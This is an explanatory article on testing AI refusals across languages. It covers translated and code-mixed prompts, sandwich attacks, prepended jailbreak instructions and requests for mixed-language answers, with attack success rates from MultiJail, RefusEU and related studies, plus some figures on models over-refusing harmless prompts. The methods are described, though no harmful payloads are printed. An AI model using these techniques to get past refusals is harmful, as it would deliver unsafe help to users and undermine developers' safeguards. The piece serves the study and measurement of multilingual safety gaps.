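# Testing AI safety refusals across languages: translated prompts, mixed-language prompts, and how to tell a language effect from a translation effect

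## What does a multilingual refusal test measure?

A large language model is a program that writes an answer to a text prompt. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon or breaking into someone's account. In a refusal test, a tester checks how well this training works by sending the model a list of harmful requests and calculating its refusal rate, the share it declines. In a multilingual refusal test, the tester sends the same list in different languages or mixtures of languages and compares the rates. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these tests arises because translation slightly changes the requests.

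### How a model learns to refuse

The first stage of a model's training teaches it to predict text, much of it from the web, but does not teach it to refuse reliably. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, most simply by supervised fine-tuning. They take example prompts paired with the answers they want, which are refusals when the prompts are harmful, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of the wanted answer more probable after its prompt.

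A model can learn to refuse from few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the training examples refusals was often enough for a model to answer around 95% of toxic prompts safely. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a training set of 80 harmful requests, matched in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. Developers can also use preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared such methods on three open models and found that the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal internally.

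Safety fine-tuning makes a model more likely to refuse the prompts in its training set. If those prompts are all in English, the model's refusal of a Thai or Somali prompt must come from generalisation, so a multilingual test partly measures how far that generalisation extends.

### From prompt to percentage

The requests usually come from a harmful-prompt benchmark, a fixed collection of requests that a safe model should decline. Testers often reuse AdvBench and HarmBench. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) drew 50 prompts from each, covering seven kinds of harm, including fraud and self-harm. He paired every English prompt with a Somali translation that he, a native speaker, had checked.

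The rest of his test is about as plain as these things get. He sent all 200 prompts to four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with one answer per prompt and the randomness setting at zero. Every prompt came with the same standing instruction, in English, to be helpful, harmless and honest. That gave 800 answers. A judge model, meaning a second language model that labels the answers of the first, sorted them into "refused", "complied" and "unclear". The judge itself declined to label 34 of them, so Dahir did those by hand. The arithmetic is short:

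refusal rate = answers labelled "refused" ÷ harmful prompts sent

refusal gap = English refusal rate − Somali refusal rate

Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts but only 7 of the 100 Somali ones, a gap of 0.93 in refusal rate. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali, a gap of 0.40. Each Somali prompt has an English counterpart, so Dahir could also compare the results pair by pair. Gemma refused only the English prompt in 40 pairs and never only the Somali one, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

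Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts scored as producing an unsafe answer, alongside or instead of a refusal rate. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) gets both rates by asking the judge whether the assistant refused and whether it produced something harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor unsafe compliance. Unsafe compliance means usable help with the harmful request, and an answer that is garbled or off the subject (a deflection) may give none. The judge in that study called 81 of Llama's 100 Somali answers "unclear".

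The test also needs harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The useful ones look a little like harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo, an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its apparent caution had little to do with harm.

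### One request in five forms

The table shows a deliberately mild placeholder, a request for help with snooping, in five forms that a test can give it.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| English | Explain how to read my sister's diary without her knowing. |
| Whole-prompt translation | Explica cómo leer el diario de mi hermana sin que ella lo sepa. |
| Code-switched | Explain cómo leer el diario de mi hermana without her knowing. |
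| Framing sentence in another language | Responde con una lista breve. Explain how to read my sister's diary without her knowing. |
| Embedded among other questions | Quelle est la capitale du Portugal ? Explain how to read my sister's diary without her knowing. Wie lange kocht ein Ei? |

Whole-prompt translation puts the entire prompt into one other language. A mixed-language prompt contains two or more languages, and code-switching is mixing languages within a sentence. A framing sentence gives an instruction or context around the request. In a sandwich attack, one harmful question sits in the middle of harmless questions in other languages.

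These forms do not all vary the same thing. The embedded version differs in more than language, because it gives the model three questions to answer while the others give it one. Translating the whole prompt changes every part of the request, so a drop in refusals cannot show which part mattered. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, therefore kept the frame of each sentence in English and translated either the words that ask for something or the words that name the harmful act. They point out that the amount of foreign text in the prompt still changes with the component they translate.

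### Resource level, and why English comes first

Testers usually choose languages by resource level, meaning how much text in a language was available for training. Developers seldom publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers use substitute measures. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource above 1% (English, German, Chinese), medium-resource from 0.1% to 1% (Thai, Hindi) and low-resource below that (Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba). An older scheme has six classes, from 0 for languages with almost no digital presence to 5 for those with rich data and strong institutional backing. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) applied this scheme in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a review of 43 studies. Nearly 90% of the datasets they examined include a class 5 language,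 and under 8% include one from class 0.

English dominates for reasons that reinforce one another. In August 2026 it was the language of 49.5% of websites in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, with Spanish second at 6.0%. Websites are not training text, but many training sets derive from Common Crawl, which acknowledges an "overrepresentation of English-language content" in its archive. Safety training then draws on whatever harmful prompts are available. For the open model in *LLM360 K2* (2025), six annotators wrote about 1,200 prompts, and the developers added public collections such as HarmfulQA, which has 1,960 prompts in English. Little was available in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues put the English-only share of the datasets catalogued in *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety data, at 78.5%.

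Testing has also focused on English. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), an early benchmark, covered only English and left other languages to future work. Developers' own checks are also patchy. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had any report of multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) describes an abridged round of single-question tests in English only.

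A researcher who wants to test refusals in Swahili generally translates a list of English prompts. Many of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed rely on automatic translation alone.

### Two accounts of why refusal might not carry over

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in another language because its training never taught it to refuse such requests in that language, even though it understands the language well enough. It may also understand too little of the language to recognise the harm. The test result is the same in both cases, since the tester sees only that the model did not refuse.

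Aziz and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages. For each model, the difference between the average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new prompt's position along that direction is its harmfulness score. Across the three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, but the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages generally scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal. When the researchers artificially pushed the activity along the direction, many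 refusals came back.

That favours the first account, at least for models of this size (7 to 9 billion weights). A result in Italian also supports it. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) found that fine-tuning on English safety examples sometimes failed to make models safer in Italian and made some of them less safe. Italian is a well-resourced language, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the cause.

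Other work suggests that models recognise harm less clearly in some languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to a model's internal representation of harm in English, though the evidence is correlational. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an earlier experiment and concluded that the carry-over is a matter of degree. These findings are compatible if the signal of harm is present in many languages but too weak in some to trigger a refusal.

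A faint signal could also come from the translation itself, which neither account covers. If translation had made the requests milder, they would score lower on harmfulness in any language.

### The language or the rewording?

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts in English and it refuses 192 (96%). The tester then machine-translates the prompts into Spanish and sends those, and the model refuses 168 (84%). The drop of 12 percentage points seems to show that the model is less safe in Spanish.

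The Spanish version of the diary prompt, however, is ambiguous. In Argentina or Chile, *leer el diario* is the everyday phrase for reading the newspaper, so the sentence can be read as an odd question about borrowing a sister's newspaper. A model that answered that question would be answering a milder request, and it might have answered the same question in English just as readily. Other translated prompts may be stilted, vaguer than the original or wrong. Even an accurate translation tends to contain translationese, detectable traces of the translation process.

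Two causes can therefore produce the drop. The language effect is the change in the model's behaviour due to the language itself, with the request otherwise equivalent. The translation effect is the change due to the prompt having gone through translation. Some papers call it translation-induced distribution shift, because the translated prompts differ from the kind of prompt that the model or the benchmark was built around. A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *x* be the refusal rate, in per cent, for English prompts reworded in just the way that the translation reworded them. Then

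96 − 84 = (96 − *x*) + (*x* − 84)

The first bracket is the translation effect and the second is the language effect. If *x* is 96, the language accounts for the whole difference. If *x* is 84, the rewording accounts for all of it, and the model is as cautious in Spanish as in English. If *x* is 80, the rewording lowered refusals by 16 points and the switch to Spanish raised them by 4. The tester has not measured *x* and cannot calculate it from 96 and 84 alone.

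Checking the translations makes a translation effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a translated prompt can keep its meaning and still be less blunt than the original. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a judge model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as preserving the intended meaning, but the paper still treats such ratings as an imperfect proxy for equivalence.

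Dahir's Somali prompts are translations, and even a carefully checked translation changes the wording, so he did not vary only the language of the prompt, as he writes. This matters little for Llama, because a gap of 93 points is too wide for a change of tone to explain, and the model stayed on topic in only 6% of its answers to harmless Somali prompts. But rewording alone could explain all of a 12-point gap.

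## What happens to refusals when the whole request is translated?

The simplest multilingual test is to translate the whole prompt. In 2023, two teams found that OpenAI's models refused nearly every harmful request in English but gave unsafe answers far more often when the same requests were in languages with little training data. In results published in 2026, some models still follow that pattern, others are almost equally safe in a dozen languages, and one gives more unsafe answers in English than in Latvian.

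### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the randomness setting at zero, translated the answers into English and labelled them by hand. They counted answers that engaged with the request as successful attacks, labelled refusals "reject", and used "unclear" for answers that were nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

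| Group | Attack success rate by language (%) | Average (%) | At least one language succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, untranslated | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| High-resource | Italian 0.6, Mandarin 2.7, Arabic 3.7, Hindi 6.5 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| Medium-resource | Ukrainian 2.3, Hebrew 7.1, Thai 10.4, Bengali 13.3 | 8.3 | 21.9 |
| Low-resource | Guarani 16.0, Hmong 28.9, Scots Gaelic 43.1, Zulu 53.1 | 35.2 | 79.0 |

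The paper's main result, the 79% in its abstract, comes from the last column, where a request counts as a success if any of its four translations drew an engaged answer. This is a sensible way to describe a determined attacker, who can try one language after another. It is a poor guide to how GPT-4 treats someone who writes in Zulu, for whom the figure is 53%.

Counting this way raises the rate even when no language is especially weak. If each of *k* versions of a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

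chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 10%, the chance that at least one version succeeds is 34% for four versions and 65% for ten. The same calculation for the four low-resource rates in the table gives 84%, a little above the 79% that Yong and colleagues observed, presumably because some requests tend to succeed in several languages and others in none. The rise from an average of 35% to a combined 79% is therefore about what four tries would produce anyway. Each request had only one try in English, so a fair comparison with the 79% would need four different English wordings of each request, which nobody tested.

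The "unclear" answers also affect which language looks least safe. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong prompts, the lowest rate for any language, but Zulu had the highest attack success rate. The Hmong rate was well below it because two thirds of GPT-4's Hmong answers were unclear. Sometimes GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the prompt into English, and sometimes it misread the request, for instance by taking a computer "script" for a theatre script.

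Yong and colleagues did not establish whether the unclear answers came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages. They suggested repeating the test with human translations or with prompts from native speakers. The smaller gaps in the table, such as the rise to 7% in Hebrew, could also be translation effects, since the translated prompts might be worded more softly.

### MultiJail

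In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used human translators, but not for the pilot that produced the paper's most dramatic numbers. For the pilot, they took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and machine-translated them into 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. They tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. Each average comes from 150 answers to the same 15 requests, so one request that got unusual answers in all ten languages could move a group's rate by almost 7 points.

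The full benchmark, MultiJail, combines the original 15 prompts with 300 opening lines from a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. With English, that makes 3,150 prompts. GPT-4 judged the responses, after agreeing closely with human labels in the pilot (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

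| Unsafe rate on MultiJail (%) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

The direction is the same as in the pilot, but GPT-3.5's rate in low-resource languages is 15%, compared with 55% in the pilot. Both tests used the same model, but the prompts, translators and languages differed. The translators probably mattered least, because Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average across the nine languages was 10.2% with human translations and 11.2% with machine translations. The most likely reason for the gap is that the 15 pilot prompts were harder, since their writers had designed them to get past safety training.

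The group averages also hide large differences between individual languages. Among low-resource languages, GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was 28.3% in Bengali but only 7.9% in Swahili, no higher than in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. The rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, was 18.1%. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would fall to 8.3%, below the medium-resource average.

Deng and colleagues distinguish accidental from deliberate use. In the accidental case, which the rates in the table describe, someone asks a harmful question in their own language and happens to get an unsafe answer. In the deliberate case, an attacker adds a jailbreak instruction, a text written to bypass the model's safety training. The researchers imitated this by putting a widely shared English jailbreak instruction in front of every prompt.

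The instruction had a much larger effect than resource level. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and to between 79% and 82% in all three groups of other languages. GPT-4's rose to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages. When the researchers translated the instruction as well, GPT-3.5's average fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest fall in low-resource languages. They suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instruction, which would mean that poor comprehension can make a model look safer.

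The right count again depends on the kind of use. The average describes the risk to an ordinary speaker, and the "any language" count describes an attacker's chances. For GPT-3.5 without the added instruction, the two figures were 10% and 45%.

### Newer models in European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites XSafety, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published with a way of prompting models to answer more safely. It also cites 2024 work by Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange on the European Union's 24 official languages, in which attacks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in languages with fewer resources. Krasnodębska, who also led the review of 43 studies described earlier, and her two co-authors then built a new test.

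Krasnodębska and colleagues' dataset, RefusEU, covers twelve European languages, with 1,400 test prompts in each. Instead of translating prompts, they had language models write harmful questions directly in each language, specifying the crime and the style, and kept a question only if two separate safety classifiers labelled it unsafe. This avoids the translation effect in the narrow sense, but the Slovenian questions are not the same as the English ones, and some may be easier to refuse.

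The table gives attack success rates for seven open models, most of them from 2024. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each average is the unweighted mean of the individual language rates, because some averages printed in the paper do not match its own rows. The paper reports slightly different figures for the two Llama models in two places, and the table uses those from the main results.

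| Model | English (%) | High-resource average (%) | Low-resource average (%) | Worst language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6 | 24.7 | 35.3 | Slovenian 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 18.5 | Latvian 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 5.7 | 16.6 | Slovenian 23.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4 | 6.7 | 11.0 | Slovenian 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | Slovenian 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | Slovenian 5.1 |
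| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | French 1.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B shows the 2023 pattern about as strongly as GPT-4 did. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference between the groups is under one percentage point, and the model gave unsafe responses less often in Polish (1.4%) than in English. Mistral Nemo was unsafe so often in English that it was safer in Lithuanian and Latvian. It was safest by far in German, where 11.4% of its responses were unsafe. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model has a much smaller gap between the groups.

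OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the lowest rates, but it nearly always gave the same stock refusal in English. Fewer than 1% of its answers to German prompts were in German, so its replies are of little use to someone who reads only German, even though they count as safe by this measure.

"Low-resource" also covers languages with more online text in RefusEU than it did in the 2023 studies. Polish and Czech have far more text online than Zulu or Hmong, so finding no difference between languages on RefusEU is no evidence about Zulu or Hmong. The 2023 studies also label languages differently from each other. Yong and colleagues class Arabic as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues class them as medium and low.

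### Does refusal training in English carry over?

The RefusEU paper also reports a training experiment that bears more directly on the cause of the gaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two Llama models that had lost most of their ability to refuse because other developers had abliterated them. Abliteration finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, as Aziz and colleagues did, and removes it from the model's computations. These models gave unsafe answers to well over half of the test prompts.

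With refusal largely gone, the smaller model had nearly the same attack success rate in high-resource languages (59.8%) as in low-resource ones (59.0%), while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 16 points. This suggests that the ordinary model's gap comes from refusals that fail to carry over across languages rather than from the questions themselves.

The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to teach the models to refuse again. Each training example paired a refusal, as the preferred answer, with an unsafe answer. The runs were meant to differ only in their mix of languages.

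| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B model: high / low-resource (%) | 70B model: high / low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | 59.8 / 59.0 | 67.2 / 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

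English training alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. But in the 70B model, the attack success rate after English training was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

The twelve-language run also had twelve times as many training pairs as the English run, so the amount of training changed along with the language mix. The run with six high-resource languages helps a little to separate the two. It had six times as many pairs as the English run, none of them in Slovenian, and the Slovenian rate was still 11.1%. This suggests that extra examples in other languages don't fully replace examples in the language itself. A run with 2,889 pairs spread over all twelve languages would have been a better check.

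Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the twelve-language mix gave the lowest rates at both model sizes, but their results show this only for the 70B model. At 8B, English-only training averaged 2.5% across all languages and the twelve-language mix 3.5%. However, English-only training also left the model answering only 23% of the Slovak prompts in Slovak. A model that switches to English may refuse more often because it learned to refuse in English, although the paper does not test that.

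In further runs, each with a single training language, training carried over better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After training in English, the 8B model had an attack success rate of 6.2% in Latvian. After training in Latvian, its rate was 35% in English, even though its rate in Latvian had fallen to 8.1%. Training carried over better between related languages. The attack success rate was 1.9% in Portuguese after Spanish training and 2.1% in Spanish after Portuguese training.

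Scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge barely changed after refusal training. But the 8B model became worse at everyday writing tasks in low-resource languages, where its average score for correctness fell from 2.1 to 1.7 out of 5 after the twelve-language training. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of them about harmful requests, and its average unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. When they increased the share of safety examples from 0% to 100%, accuracy on two general tests dropped from 47% to 35%.

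### What Anthropic publishes about its own models

The open models above are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. For the most capable systems, outsiders depend largely on system cards, the reports developers publish with a release. Anthropic's abridged tests of Claude 4.1 were in English only, but a year later its main test of harmful requests was multilingual.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests using single prompts from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model's harmless response rate, the share of answers that did not facilitate the requested harm, was 94.67% when testers reached it directly and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where a standing instruction guides it. In the same seven languages, the model refused 0% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects when reached directly and 0.34% on claude.ai.

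These results pool all seven languages into one rate, so a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.1 is weaker in Hindi than in English. If each language had the same number of prompts and six of them stood at 96%, the seventh would be at about 86.7% when the overall rate was 94.67%. All seven are also high- or medium-resource languages on the scale that Deng and colleagues used, so the figure is not evidence about Zulu or Somali.

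A harmless response rate also differs from a refusal rate, because a garbled answer counts as harmless without being a refusal. Conversely, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, and the graders marked those responses as failures.

The figures are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic warns that results for its older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating the evaluations, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced new, harder safeguard tests. Comparisons within a single card are safer. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5 in direct use, mostly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate than Opus 5 had, again mainly on that subject. Because the results pool all seven languages,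 nobody outside the company can see whether such a decline is the same in each. Models are also replaced quickly. Fable 5.1 had a successor by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Why the old pattern does not hold for every model

A language's resource level is only an indirect predictor of refusal, which depends mostly on safety training and how far that training carries over to other languages. A developer can break the link between resource level and refusal by adding safety examples in a low-resource language, and one had done so by the time of the MultiJail tests. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia, had an unsafe rate of 6.0% in Javanese, lower than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its rates were 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili, for which it had no such training.

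A weak model can have a lower unsafe rate in low-resource languages without being any better at judging requests, because many of its answers there are unusable. On MultiJail, Llama2-chat had an unsafe rate of 1.7% in low-resource languages and 2.2% in high-resource ones, but a third of its low-resource answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Vicuna, a model without specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English prompts and 29% of the low-resource ones, but 62% of its low-resource answers were unusable.

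The relation between a language's resources and a model's safety in that language changes as models improve. A model that barely understands a language does little harm in it. A model that understands the language but refuses mainly in English shows the classic safety gap, which wider safety training or better transfer of refusals from English can then close. Llama-3.1-8B seems to be at the middle stage, with the gap still open, for Latvian and Slovenian, as do the small models in Dahir's Somali test and in the work of Aziz and colleagues.

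### How much of the change is in the models?

GPT-4's 35% rate in low-resource languages in 2023 and gpt-oss-20b's 1.2% rate were measured with different languages, prompts and judges, each of which can change a rate substantially. Some of the gap is surely progress, but some may come from these differences in testing.

The two 2023 studies give a rough idea of the size of such effects. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 with randomness set to zero, and they have five languages in common besides English.

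| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Yong and colleagues (%) | Deng and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mandarin | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 12.7 |

Most of the rates are close, but the Thai rate in one study is twice that in the other, and the Italian rates differ by a factor of four. If these columns came from two successive models, a reader would probably conclude that the newer one was safer in Thai.

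The prompts can account for much larger differences. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on a second benchmark for toxic language, RTP-LX. The model's attack success rate in Slovenian was 33.7% on RefusEU and 11.0% on RTP-LX, while in Polish it was 2.3% on RefusEU and 7.7% on RTP-LX. The gap between the two language groups was 16 points on RefusEU and 6 points on RTP-LX for the same model.

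Judges may also be stricter in one language than in another. While building RefusEU, the researchers collected answers for training and kept those that at least one of two safety classifiers had labelled unsafe. A human reviewer later read 100 of them per language in English translation and agreed that the answer was dangerous in 96 cases for Polish but only 57 for German. The final test scores use a stricter rule, in which a third model settles disagreements, so the error there is probably smaller. Still, a judge that wrongly flags more answers in one language can make a model look less safe in that language when it isn't.

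Decoding settings, which control how much randomness there is in an answer, seem to matter less. Deng and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on GPT-3.5 with some randomness and averaged three runs. The unsafe rate over the nine languages rose from 10.2% to 11.4%, and the order of the resource groups stayed the same.

Comparing models within one study isolates the effect of the model, because every model gets the same prompts and the same judge. On MultiJail, the unsafe rate in low-resource languages was 10.2% for GPT-4 and 14.9% for GPT-3.5. On RefusEU, the averages for low-resource languages ranged from 35.3% for Mistral Nemo to 1.2% for gpt-oss-20b. Differences that large on identical prompts must come mainly from the models, so a wide gap between languages is avoidable, at least in European ones. It is harder to say how much models as a whole have improved since 2023, because none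 of these studies tested a 2023 model alongside a 2026 one.

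## What happens when languages are mixed within one prompt?

A tester can also mix languages within one prompt by switching between them from word to word, translating one complete component of the request, or writing the framing sentence and the request in different languages.

Models refuse prompts that mix languages word by word much less often than they refuse English prompts, but they give confused answers to many of the prompts they no longer refuse. Translating only one component of a prompt has a smaller effect, which depends on the component and the model.

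Safety papers generally use "code-switching" for language changes both between and within sentences. Linguists use some of these terms differently. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "code-switching" for changes between sentences and calls mixing within a sentence "code-mixing". It also explains that bilingual people tend to switch where the word order of the two languages lines up, and avoid switching between a word's root and its ending. The most widely cited mixed-language tests ignore these habits, so their prompts look little like what bilingual people write.

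### Ten languages in one sentence

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, started from the 315 prompts in MultiJail. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They gave GPT-4o all ten language versions of each prompt and asked it to write one sentence with words from all of them. The sentences contain about eight languages on average, and about a fifth of the text is English.

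GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal phrase and whether it showed an understanding of the request. The table gives unweighted averages for the six models in the main comparison.

| Prompt language | Attack success rate (%) | Refusal phrase present (%) | Request understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 97.5 | 92.8 |
| Chinese | 17.0 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
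| Korean | 21.6 | 81.6 | 87.0 |
| Javanese | 26.0 | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Ten-language mixture | 30.4 | 54.2 | 74.4 |

In Yoo and colleagues' results, the attack success rate rises from 14.2% in English to 30.4% with mixed-language prompts. That is an increase of 114%, not the 46.7% that they report and later papers repeat. The 46.7% figure seems to be the English rate as a share of the mixed rate (14.2 / 30.4).

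The English baseline is also odd. The refusal and attack success rates in the first row add up to 111.7%, so at least 11.7% of the English answers must have received both labels. Yoo and colleagues point out that an answer can open with a refusal and then give harmful detail, but this would have to happen in most of the successful English attacks. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the same English prompts, while the rate here is 15.4% for a later version of GPT-3.5. The most likely reason is that the judge used here labels answers unsafe more readily. One of the researchers checked 120 of the judge's labels by hand and found close agreement, but all 120 answers were to mixed-language prompts, so the check does not cover the English baseline.

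Refusals fell by 43 points, so a stricter judge would probably still find a gap between English and mixed-language prompts. But the attack success rate rose by only 16 points. At least 15% of the answers to mixed prompts neither refused nor gave anything unsafe, and the models failed to understand about a quarter of the mixed prompts. For example, GPT-3.5 answered one by translating a phrase from the prompt into several languages.

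Some of the effect also comes from the wording of the translations. Yoo and colleagues made a second set of mixed prompts from the same requests and ten languages, but used a language model's translations instead of MultiJail's human ones. The average attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, the refusal rate rose from 54.2% to 61.6%, and the share of prompts the tested models understood rose from 74.4% to 84.7%. They suspect that the human translators used slang that hinted at the harm, while the translating model used formal, direct words that made the harm easier to spot.

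This is close to a direct measurement of a translation effect, because the translator changed while the languages stayed the same. The effect accounts for 4 of the 16 points between English and the mixture. The instructions for mixing also changed slightly, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the translator. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining 12 points comes from the languages themselves and how much from the strangeness of a sentence that mixes eight of them.

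The mixture was the most successful form of attack on every model except Claude 3 Sonnet, on which it succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Korean. Yoo and colleagues think that Anthropic, the original source of most MultiJail prompts, probably used them to train Claude. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of how Claude would handle unfamiliar mixed-language requests.

### Mixing the answer as well as the prompt

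Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) mixed languages more crudely in *Multilingual Blending*. They chose 120 openly harmful questions and used Google Translate to translate each word separately into a language picked at random from a short list. They then translated each mixture back into English and compared the result with the original question using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They kept a mixture only if the similarity score was above 0.9.

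GPT-4o's attack success rate (reported as the "bypass rate") was between 0% and 6% in each of twelve languages used alone, but it reached 40% in mixtures of four languages. GPT-3.5's highest rate was 16% in a single language and 67% in a mixture.

In the mixed condition, though, the researchers also told the models to answer in a mixture of languages. For three of the mixtures, an appendix separates the effect of this instruction from the effect of mixing languages in the prompt. The table shows the averages, with the English-only rates from the single-language test in the first row.

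| Prompt | Answer demanded | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| English | Mixed | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | English | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 53.8 | 29.7 |

For GPT-4o, requiring a mixed-language answer more than doubled the rate when the prompt was mixed, but made no difference when the prompt was in English. The 40% figure therefore overstates the effect of mixing the prompt alone, which produced a rate of 13% on these three mixtures.

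The scoring also makes the bypass rate a poor measure of unsafe compliance. Song and colleagues translated the answers into English and scored them with Perspective API, which detects toxic language. It can miss calm, accurate instructions for doing something dangerous, and it can flag a hostile answer that gives no help. The researchers read the answers, however, and report that most were relevant to the questions.

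They also concluded that mixtures of about four languages are the most effective. GPT-4o's rate peaked at five, four and three languages in their three series of mixtures. These peaks may be noise, because two sets of four languages appear twice in the paper with different results. GPT-4o's rates were 13% and 11% for one set and 18% and 20% for the other, presumably because the random assignment of words differed. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, attack success kept rising up to ten languages.

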